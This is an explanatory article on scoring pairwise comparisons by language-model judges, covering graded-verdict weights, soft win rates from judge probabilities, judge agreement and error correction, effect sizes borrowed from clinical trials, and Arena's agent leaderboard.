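Suppose a judge grades ten comparisons between A and B. A is slightly better in five, B is much better in two, and three are ties.

| Scoring rule | A's total | B's total | A's share | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 6.5 | 3.5 | 65.0% | +108 |
| Equal steps | 5.25 | 4.75 | 52.5% | +17 |
| Arena-Hard's weights | 6.5 | 7.5 | 46.4% | −25 |

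The same verdicts put A ahead under equal steps and B ahead under Arena-Hard's weights. A and B tie when a big win counts as much as 2.5 slight wins, and the two benchmarks use values on either side of that. The verdicts aren't enough to determine which weighting is right, because the judge said "much better" without saying how much.

No fixed pair of weights can suit every prompt. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, B won two prompts through tiny improvements, and A won the third by fixing a critical medical error. With equal steps, one big win counts as much as two slight ones, so the models tie. Arena-Hard's weights give A 60%. Both results are closer to the illustration's stated values than A's plain win rate of 33%, but those values favour A by 250 to 1, and neither result comes near that. The top grade covers everything from a clearly better essay to a life-saving correction, so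 evaluators who care about rare disasters need a separate severity scale.

The choice of weights may matter less in practice. Yorke scored the same verdicts with equal steps and with Arena-Hard's weights and reached the same conclusions. That study compared different instructions to a judge, using one pair of models, so it isn't much evidence about a leaderboard where many models are nearly level. An evaluator can easily check by ranking the models with both sets of weights. If two models swap places, readers should know that their order depends on the weights.

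Grades are particularly useful for close calls. In the earlier example about formatting, a mild preference for A's style gave A a win rate of 52.4%, although B usually won the decisive comparisons. If the judges had graded the close calls "slightly better" and the others "much better", B would have led, with A's share at 49.2% using equal steps and 46.0% using Arena-Hard's weights.

*WildBench* also uses the grades to limit the effect of length. If the winning answer is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters, a slight win becomes a tie, while a big win still counts in full. This seems sensible, since length alone is more likely to explain a slight preference than a strong one. But it will also turn some slight wins that the longer answer deserved into ties.

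### The case for discarding the size of a win

All of this assumes that judges can measure the size of a difference well enough for it to be useful. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that they often can't. A gap between scores of 0.81 and 0.86 is hard to interpret, because scores can bunch near the top of the scale and the same score can mean different things for different subjects or versions of the judge. An evaluator who discards such sizes loses little and can still report a win rate. A model with a 65% win rate gives the better answer about two-thirds of the time, even if the judge's scale shifts.

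Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that human voters' standards shifted while their preferences between models held steady, which fits this argument. Zhong and colleagues also found that scores bunched together when their judge rated each set of hypotheses separately from 1 to 5. On the scientific topics, 95% to 98% of its ratings were 4.0 or higher.

Sood tested the argument on 480 answers scored by GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, with GPT-5's scores as the reference. The cheap judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with the reference scores. But when it scored two answers differently, it gave the higher score to the better answer 73.6% of the time.

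The contrast between those last two figures is weaker than it looks. The 73.6% leaves out ties, and counting each tie as half right lowers it to 64.1%. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on the better answer about 63% of the time. The data show that this judge was weak, but not that it was better at ordering answers than at measuring them.

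A smaller test compared answers to the same prompt. The judge was right in 22 of the 26 cases where it gave the answers different scores, but 18 of those cases involved a deliberately unhelpful model. In the other eight, it was right four times.

Landesberg gives stronger evidence that separate scores lose information. The study covers best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one to show the user. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Suppose the four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If they all tie, the system has to pick one at random, and the average quality of its pick is 0.74 instead of 0.90.

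Across the whole benchmark, selecting by GPT-5's scores gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have given. On the 7,000 pairs described earlier, direct comparison broke most of the ties and raised this figure from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some deliberately easy pairs made the overall results look better.

However, comparing pairs doesn't always work better. Landesberg also had judges compare all six pairs among four answers and choose the overall winner. GPT-4.1 mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement this way and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

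Both studies mostly concern answers that a judge scored one at a time. In a graded comparison, the judge sees both answers before deciding how much better one is. This could avoid many of the ties that separate scoring produces, while still recording some of the size of the difference, which a plain verdict leaves out. Sood's objection would still apply if judges used the grades inconsistently.

Sood also accepts that win rates aren't enough for some purposes, such as setting a safety threshold or weighing costs against benefits. For those purposes, an unreliable measure of the size of the difference between two models is a reason to find a better measure.

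### Whether judges agree on the grade

Yorke measured how consistently judges use Arena-Hard's five grades. The study used 500 prompts and fixed answers from two closely matched models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged the answers three times, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score barely changed, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between any two runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on about 21.2% of prompts.

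The changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score, but the small remaining shift could still affect a ranking. Yorke used Arena-Hard's scoring method and compared the results with published judgments of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

Yorke measured agreement on the grade itself with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting makes a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" count less than one between "much worse" and "much better".

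| Judges | Agreement on the five grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 again | 0.763 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 |

A judge agreed with itself much more than with other judges, so repeating one judge's verdicts wouldn't remove most of the disagreement. The figures may understate how well judges agree in other evaluations, because the two models were nearly level, which makes close calls more common, and because Claude and Gemini judged the answers only once, with different settings. Newer judges may also agree more.

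The grades did help predict which verdicts would last. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had rated the answers equal overall, but only 5.5% of the time when it had given the strongest grade to the same model in both orders. This could mean that strong grades mark large differences in quality, or only differences the judge is confident about. Those often go together, but a judge can also be confident about a small difference, such as a single spelling mistake.

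A strong grade can also be badly wrong. One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' code on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. A later run with the same instructions reversed the verdict.

Changing the judge's instructions also shifted the scale, much as Sood would expect. In another version, Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for only a label, without reasoning, and dropped some other instructions. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Outcomes changed on 41.6% of prompts, mostly from a win to a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The new instructions changed which answer the judge rated higher much less than they changed how large a difference it required for a win.

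The label-only judge was also far more consistent, changing only 5.6% of outcomes on a rerun. That doesn't make it more accurate, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly consistent without ever showing which model is better.

HypoArena similarly compares two newer judges, but only on whether they chose a win, tie or loss. They agreed in 66.3% of comparisons, and their overall rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Zhong and colleagues also collected 1,500 comparisons from human experts, whose ranking closely matched the main judge's. The experts could only choose A, B or a tie and say how confident they were. Their verdicts therefore support the order of the models, but can't show whether "much better" marked larger differences than "slightly better".

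### Making grades more dependable

Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge don't define the boundary between "slightly better" and "significantly better", so two judges could see the same difference and grade it differently. An evaluator could make grades more consistent by defining each one by its consequences. "Slightly better" might mean that a user could work with either answer, and "much better" that a user with the worse answer would have to start again. GDPval's experts graded GPT-5's losses in a similar way. Clear definitions should also make the weights easier to choose, because an evaluator can ask how bad it is for a user to have to start again. It is less certain how much they would improve agreement between language-model judges.

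A scale with only a few levels probably loses little information. When Landesberg rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels, the results hardly changed, because the judge had used only about 20 different scores. A 100-point scale doesn't make the judge more precise, and it can lead readers to take small gaps seriously.

Repeating the judgment also helps. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. On a sample of 500 prompts, this reduced ties for the top score from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only for the top two answers, and only when they were close, raised the share to 51.0% with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20. The gain in accuracy was small compared with the drop in ties, which suggests that many of the ties were broken almost at random.

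These results are for separate scores, and Yorke didn't test whether averaging repeated grades improves accuracy. Averaging should reduce random variation between runs, but it can't correct a judge that consistently rates small differences as large. Using several different judges can at least reveal that problem. Two judges can pick the same winner every time and still disagree about the size of every win, so an evaluator who publishes a graded score should report how well the judges agree on the grade as well as on the winner.

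Even imperfect grades can make an evaluation more efficient. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' simulations, using how far apart the verdicts were as well as their direction cut the number of prompts needed to detect a small lead by about 19%.

Agreement between judges can also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) studies reward models, which learn to score answers from people's preferences. Its best method estimates the strength of a preference from how much annotators agree, and the paper also reports results for strengths that the annotators stated themselves. On the RewardBench 2 test, the agreement-based method scored 3.0 percentage points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and it matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. This suggests that strength of preference is worth recording, even if asking for it directly isn't always the best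 way to measure it. However, agreement can overstate strength, because annotators can all agree about a difference that hardly matters.

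## Using the judge's probability instead of its pick

Before a language-model judge writes "A" or "B", it calculates how likely each word is to come next. The printed verdict doesn't show whether A had a 55% or a 99% chance. An evaluator who uses these probabilities keeps some of the information that a plain win rate discards, without having to ask the judge for a grade such as "much better". But the probabilities measure the judge's certainty, which can be high even when the difference is very small.

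### Where the probability comes from

If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the judge's raw scores for the words "A" and "B", A's probability is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

A lead of 2 for "A" gives a probability of 88%. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists this method and two others. An evaluator can also ask the same question many times and count how often the judge picks A, or tell the judge to state a probability as a number. Repeating the question takes more compute and gives a rough estimate. If A's true probability is 70%, the share of A picks in ten tries will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

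When a judge scores both answers, the evaluator can convert the difference between the scores into a probability. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package for running such evaluations, uses a smooth curve on which equal scores give 50% and larger differences move the probability towards 0% or 100%. Someone has to choose how steep the curve is, ideally by fitting it to human votes.

All these probabilities can depend on which answer came first. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives A 80% when A comes first and 40% when B comes first, A's averaged probability is 60%.

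### The soft win rate

The soft win rate is the average of the judge's probabilities over all $n$ prompts:

$$\text{soft win rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.55 on six prompts and 0.10 on the other four. Counting picks gives A a win rate of 60%, a lead of 70 Elo points. The soft win rate is $(6 \times 0.55 + 4 \times 0.10)/10 = 37\%$, which puts B ahead by 92 points. Counting picks rounds each 0.55 up to a full win, although the judge barely favoured A.

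*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of judges that favour their own answers, counts the more likely word as the winner and uses the result to approximate the average probability. According to the paper, the approximation is good when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but in the example, six of the ten are close to 0.5.

Which number is better depends on calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, A is better in 80% of the pairs where the judge gives A an 80% chance. If the judge in the example is well calibrated, A should have the better answer on about 3.7 of the ten prompts, so 60% is misleading. But if the judge were far more confident, with all its log-odds ten times as large, its picks would stay the same while the 0.55s would become 0.88s, the 0.10s would become practically zero, and the soft win rate would be 53%.

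Qian and colleagues compared using picks with using probabilities in Bradley-Terry fits, which can count a probability of 0.55 as 0.55 of a win for one side and 0.45 for the other. If a judge's probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, both methods produce the same ranking. Real judges' probabilities often contradict each other, and picks can then rank better because they ignore how large the probabilities are, which is unreliable. That is a good reason to keep counting picks when nobody has checked the probabilities. For panels of judges, they propose fitting a separate noise scale for each judge, so that an inconsistent judge's probabilities count for less. The fit needs no human labels, and it ranked machine-written texts better than averaging the panel.

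### A probability of 0.99 can describe a trivial difference

Like a lopsided vote, a probability of 0.99 may mean only that one answer has an obvious spelling mistake. The probability can also be 0.50 when the difference between the answers is important. Suppose two models give opposite advice about a drug dose, and the judge doesn't know which is right. It should give each answer 0.50, although one of them could seriously harm the patient.

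A soft win rate can therefore be high for a model that is worse on average. Suppose the judge gives model A a 0.99 probability of winning on each of eight prompts, where its advantage is better spelling, and 0.30 on each of two prompts where its advice is dangerous. Its soft win rate is 85%. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because all ten probabilities could already be accurate.

The judge's certainty rises with the margin between two answers when differences of the same size are equally easy to see on every prompt. Random-utility models express this assumption as a constant noise scale. It is fairly plausible for a narrow task, such as summarizing news articles for the same readers, and much less so for a mixture of recipes and medical questions. Landesberg's judge was right more often when the gap in quality was large, so certainty and margin are at least related in practice.

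Even under that assumption, the average probability doesn't give the average margin. The log-odds of 0.55 and 0.10 are 0.20 and −2.20, so A's average margin in the ten-prompt example would be −0.76 times the noise scale. Converting the 37% soft win rate to log-odds gives only −0.53. The log-odds can be averaged across prompts if the judge gives probabilities, but not if it gives only a single verdict on each. However, the log-odds of 0.99 and 0.999 are 4.6 and 6.9, and few judges are likely to be accurate enough for that difference to be meaningful.

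### AlpacaEval's continuous preferences

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one baseline, adopted soft win rates in version 2.0. In the first version, GPT-4 picked between each model's answer and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, and turned the judge's word probabilities into what the project calls continuous preferences.

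Continuous preferences didn't remove the bias toward long answers, because a judge that favours long answers will also give them higher probabilities. People tend to prefer longer answers too. In AlpacaEval's tests, a rule that always picked the longer answer matched the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single annotator did (65.7%).

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for answer length that became the default. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the new predictions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being preferred on some prompt, which is a log-odds of 0.405, and its extra length accounts for 0.3 of that. Without the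 length advantage, its log-odds would be 0.105, which is a 52.6% chance.

According to AlpacaEval, length control raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, measured a correlation of 0.908 on 20 top models. Strong models are closer together, so they are harder to rank, which may explain much of the difference. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model, partly because it doesn't measure the risks a model could pose.

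### What the most likely verdict leaves out

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether a judge finds the better answer more often if you use the mean of its possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, instead of its most likely verdict. Four judges scored answers separately, scored them side by side, or picked one. The mean agreed with human labels more often in 92 of 120 cases.

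| Judge and task, without written reasoning | Most likely verdict | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct pick | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct pick | 58.9% | 68.6% |

These figures are for RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, with a tie counted as half right. When the judge scored each answer separately, most of the gain from using the mean score came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely score, on a scale from 1 to 9, was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. On those pairs, using the mean identified the better answer 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credit for a tie. This accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points that GPT-4o gained.

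For direct picks, the gain came from combining the two answer orders before choosing a winner. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.45 in the other. The picks conflict, so an evaluator who compares only picks records a tie, but the average probability is 0.675, which favours A. When Llama reasoned before each verdict and could also declare ties, averaging the probabilities first raised the accuracy of its most likely verdict from 56.7% to 73.1%.

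Reasoning before the verdict made the probabilities less informative. For GPT-4o's direct picks, the standard deviation of the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning, which leaves only one likely verdict. They advise skipping the reasoning with large judges, but this can make small judges much less accurate. On the MT-bench pairs, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B's direct picks fell from 75.4% with reasoning to 33.4% without it. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models that reason by default may behave differently.

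### Training judges to predict how votes split

An evaluator may want a probability that matches the share of people who would prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict that share. If eight in ten people would prefer B, the correct probability for B is 0.8, and a judge that outputs 1 is wrong even though it agrees with the majority.

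The most successful method needs only one vote per prompt. The judge states a probability $p$ that B is better, and $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. The training reward is

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

If eight in ten people prefer B, a judge that outputs 1 scores 0.80 on average, while one that outputs 0.8 scores 0.84, the highest possible average. The judge therefore scores best when its probability matches the share of people who prefer B, even though it gets only one vote per prompt. Training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each also worked better than training a judge to match the observed shares for 5,000 prompts with ten votes each.

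Training reduced Gemma's typical error in the predicted share from 34 percentage points, using the original model's word probabilities, to 28. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one fitted constant, reduced it to 29 without retraining. For Qwen, the error fell from 42 points to 30 with training and to 34 with temperature scaling. Training also raised the share of pairs where Qwen picked the same answer regardless of answer order from 65% to 90%.

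Li and colleagues generated the votes in these experiments by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as various invented people, so the judges learned to predict the votes of a simulated population. The team also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each judged. The trained Gemma agreed with the majority of the experts 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This is evidence that its picks tend to match people's, but not that it can predict how real people's votes split.

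### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove the resulting bias. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, here the chance that it picks A when people prefer A. Let $q_0$ be its specificity, the chance that it picks B when people prefer B. If $\hat p$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked A, the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend is

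$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge is biased toward A's style and recognizes 90% of A's real wins but only 70% of B's. If it picks A 60% of the time, the corrected win rate is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 50\%$, so A's whole lead came from the judge's errors.

The evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from pairs that people have also judged, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval around the uncorrected 60% is about ±3 percentage points. If the error rates come from 100 pairs that A won and 100 that B won, the interval around the corrected 50% is about ±10 points.

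Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the win rates of six older Chatbot Arena models. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to estimate its errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

An evaluator could instead estimate the win rate directly from the same human votes. The formulas imply that, for two evenly matched models, a judge that is equally accurate whichever model people prefer must agree with people at least 85.4% of the time to give a better estimate, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges in the Chatbot Arena test was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

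The formula applies to picks. For probabilities, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference. Its simplest version measures the judge's average error on the pairs with human votes and subtracts it from the judge's overall soft win rate. If A's soft win rate is 57% on those pairs but people chose A 52% of the time, the judge overestimates A by 5 points, so an overall soft win rate of 58% is corrected to 53%.

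### When correction makes a comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can go badly wrong. The paper mainly considers judges that mark single answers right or wrong.

Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. It also accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, perhaps because B's sound more convincing. The judge then accepts 66% of A's answers overall and 74% of B's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on A's answers gives 60% for A and 73.3% for B, so B's false lead grows from 8 percentage points to 13.3.

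The amount of growth depends on Youden's $J$, the denominator of the correction formula:

$$J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Using the same error rates for both models divides any mismatch between them by $J$, which is 0.6 in the example. If $J$ were 0.1, the same 8-point false lead would become 80 points.

Fiedler found a real case with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw results and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction (95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

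Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models performed about equally well and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

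A direct comparison avoids part of this problem, because one verdict covers both models. But a leaderboard combines many pairs, and a judge that favours its own family of models will have different error rates for different pairs, so an evaluator who corrects every pair with the same two numbers takes the same risk.

### Putting a judge's ratings on the human scale

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used probabilities to predict the Elo ratings that human voters on Arena gave 55 models. Eight judges each scored both answers in about 25,000 pairs on six criteria, in both orders. With the scores reduced to wins, ties and losses, the judges ranked the models well but exaggerated the gaps between them. They rated strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 points.

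The team then converted each score difference $s$ into a probability and put that into the Bradley-Terry fit:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The steepness $\beta$ was chosen to match human votes on the other 54 models, so no vote on the model under test affected the curve. For most judges, $\beta$ was close to 0.5, which turns a 1-point difference into a 62% chance of winning and a 4-point difference into 88%. This seems reasonable, since judges agreed with human voters 53% of the time when the score difference was tiny and 85% when it was more than 4 points. The average error fell to 17.9 Elo points, and the order of the models barely changed.

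Most of this improvement probably came from shrinking the judges' exaggerated leads to the size of the human ones, rather than from knowing which wins were clear and which were narrow. When the team ignored the size of each score difference and counted every win as a 75% chance, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the fitted curve in the same test. The comparison is slightly unfair because they picked 75% after seeing the results.

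A test with a panel of eight judges supports this. Taking the panel's most common verdict gave an average error of 56.0 points, higher than the 47.6 for a single judge, perhaps because a panel's verdicts are even more decisive. Averaging the eight judges' fitted probabilities reduced the error to 15.9 points.

Kargi and Salinas also use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors. For each model that already has human ratings, they divide the error in the judge's rating by that rating's standard error, then sort the results from smallest to largest. For a 90% target and $n$ models, they take the value in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 26th smallest for 27 models. They multiply a new model's standard error by this value to get the distance from its rating to each end of the interval.

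| Results across eight judges | Wins, ties and losses | Fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in Elo points | 45.9 | 17.9 |
| Median width of the interval | 132 to 261 | 74 to 143 |
| Intervals containing the human rating (target 90%) | 88.6% to 97.9% | 92.1% to 96.4% |

Even the narrowest of these medians, 74 points, is almost three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November leaderboard. The method can give a new model a rough place in the ranking without collecting votes on it, but it can't show which of the leading models is best.

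The 90% target also depends on new models and prompts resembling the old ones. When the team reused the old error figures, the intervals contained the human rating only 71.2% of the time on a newer set of Arena votes and 82.4% of the time on French votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. The curve carried over well for the five judges in that test. For two Qwen judges, score differences had little relation to French voters' preferences, and one of the two changed its pick on 46.8% of pairs when the answers were shown in the opposite order. For the other five, recalculating the error figures from human ratings on the new data restored coverage to about 94%, so the method needs fresh human votes from time to time.

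## Reporting the difference as an effect size

Correcting a judge's errors makes a win rate more accurate, but the corrected rate still measures only how often a model wins. An effect size measures how large a difference is, and the win rate is one of several that an evaluator could publish. Two effect sizes computed from the same data can lead to different conclusions about which model is better.

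### Five measures of one comparison

In the invented 60/40 example, model A scores 1 point higher than B on 60 prompts and 4 points lower on the other 40. The table gives five common effect sizes for A against B.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, or probability of superiority | wins ÷ prompts | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| Net win share | (wins − losses) ÷ prompts | +20 points | +0.4 to +38 |
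| Win ratio | wins ÷ losses | 1.5 | 1.01 to 2.23 |
| Mean difference | average of A's score minus B's | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Standardised paired difference | mean difference ÷ spread of the differences | −0.41 | −0.6 to −0.2 |

Without ties, an evaluator can convert any one of the win rate, net win share and win ratio into the other two. With ties, the evaluator can no longer calculate the win ratio from the other two alone, because it leaves out the ties. In the earlier example with 18 wins, 80 ties and 2 losses, A's win rate is 58% and its net win share is 16 points, but its win ratio is 9.

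The mean difference keeps the unit of the original scale, so it is the easiest of the five to use in a decision. If each point saved a user two minutes of editing, choosing B over A would save 200 minutes over the 100 prompts.

The standardised paired difference removes the unit, so that evaluators can compare results from different scales. It divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

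$$\frac{-1.0}{\sqrt{0.6 \times (1+1)^2 + 0.4 \times (-4+1)^2}} = \frac{-1.0}{2.45} = -0.41$$

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating standardised differences of about 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The label can depend on which of two spreads evaluators choose to divide by. For the same scores, dividing by the typical spread of the models' scores (1.25 points), instead of the spread of the differences between them, gives −0.80, which makes B's lead large instead of somewhere between small and medium.

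Dividing by the spread can make the standardised difference infinite, a problem that Bradley-Terry strengths also have. If A were better by exactly 1 point on every prompt, the differences would have no spread and the standardised difference would be infinite. A standardised difference is therefore hard to interpret without the mean difference beside it.

### Significance and size

A difference is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would be unlikely, usually with a probability below 5%, when the true difference is zero. By that standard, the intervals for the 60/40 example show that A's lead in wins and B's lead in average score are both significant.

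A's lead is barely statistically significant under the bell-curve approximation. An exact binomial test, which doesn't use that approximation, gives a p-value of 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that B has a higher average is much stronger.

Neither result shows whether the lead is large enough to matter. To judge that, the evaluator has to decide on the smallest difference worth acting on, preferably before seeing the data. For example, a firm might switch models only for a win rate of at least 55%.

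| Wins | 95% interval | Significant? | Is the win rate at least 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 44.6% to 73.7% | No | Possibly |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% | Barely | Possibly |
| 600 of 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.0% | Yes | Very probably |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.0% to 53.0% | Yes | Almost certainly not |

The last row has a significant result, but the firm should keep its current model. The first row's result isn't significant, but a large lead is still quite possible, so it may be worth collecting more data.

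### What medicine learned from counting wins

Medical statisticians have debated a similar choice for more than a decade. Trials of heart drugs often record several kinds of event, such as deaths and hospital admissions. The traditional analysis uses only the time to the first event, so if a patient has a short hospital stay in March and dies in April, only the hospital stay counts.

Marc Buyse's *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (2010) proposes an alternative that compares every treated patient with every untreated patient. The most important outcome decides each comparison, and the next outcome is used only if the first doesn't show which patient did better. The share of comparisons that treated patients lose is then subtracted from the share they win, which gives the net win share. *The win ratio* (Pocock, Ariti and colleagues, 2012) also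 compares patients on the most serious outcome first, but divides the wins by the losses.

Trialists could now put death ahead of a hospital stay without deciding how many hospital stays are as bad as one death. They could also combine outcomes that have no common unit. The EMPULSE trial, which Voors, Angermann and colleagues published in 2022, tested the drug empagliflozin on people in hospital with acute heart failure. It compared patients on deaths, then on heart-failure events, then on a symptom questionnaire. Empagliflozin won 53.9% of the comparisons and lost 39.7%, for a win ratio of 1.36.

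About two-thirds of those wins came from the questionnaire, where a 5-point difference on a 100-point scale was enough. A reader who sees only the 1.36 could easily think it mostly reflects fewer deaths. Butler, Stockbridge and Packer (2024) called the win ratio "seductive but potentially misleading" in the title of a commentary. The usual remedy is to report the wins and losses for each outcome and the absolute differences, such as how many fewer patients died.

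Absolute differences are also needed because a ratio can be large even when the benefit is tiny. A treatment with 18 wins and 2 losses has a win ratio of 9 regardless of the number of ties, but its net win share falls from 16 percentage points with 80 ties to 1.6 with 980. The number of ties depends partly on the length of the trial, since patients who are tied after one year may not be tied after three. For AI models, it depends partly on the difficulty of the prompts, because easy prompts produce more ties.

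Clinical trials usually have to compare different patients, but two AI models can answer the same prompt. An evaluator who copies the medical method and compares every answer from A with every answer from B, regardless of prompt, can get a different winner. In the 60/40 example, A scores 7 on 60 prompts and 4 on the other 40, while B scores 6 on the same 60 and 8 on the other 40. With the medical method, A wins only when a 7 is compared with a 6. That happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons, so A's win rate falls from 60% to 36% and its win ratio from 1.5 to 0.56.

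Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after David Hand. Both percentages are legitimate, but only the 60% measures how often one model gives the better answer to a given prompt. Standard software for the "probability of superiority" often calculates the other percentage, so a report should state which answers the evaluator compared.

### Arena's net improvement for agents

Arena moved away from counting wins when it began ranking agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. A user can easily compare two short answers, but comparing two hour-long coding sessions would take much more work. Arena launched the Agent Arena leaderboard on June 4, 2026, without pairwise votes. It assigns one randomly chosen model to each session and measures how the session goes.

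The original score, which Arena (2026) calls "net improvement", combined five signals. Arena checked whether users marked tasks as successful, whether their praise outnumbered their complaints, and whether they accepted the agent's fixes after correcting it. It also counted how many attempts an agent needed to recover from a failed command, and penalised agents for calling tools that didn't exist.

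Net improvement is a treatment effect, the same kind of quantity that a drug trial measures. Let $Y(j)$ be the outcome that a session would have if model $j$ handled it. The effect of choosing model $j$ is

$$\tau_j = E[Y(j)] - \sum_k b_k \, E[Y(k)]$$

where $E$ means the average over sessions and $b_k$ is the weight of model $k$ in the baseline. Arena typically gives every model the same weight, so the baseline is the average model.

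Nobody can observe how the same session would have gone with another model. Random assignment solves this, because the sessions that happened to get model $j$ are a fair sample of all sessions. If some models are more likely to be chosen than others, the estimate has to allow for that. Let $p_i$ be the chance of choosing the model that session $i$ received. A self-normalised estimate, the type Arena uses, then has the form

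$$\hat{E}[Y(j)] = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ with model } j} Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i \text{ with model } j} 1 / p_i}$$

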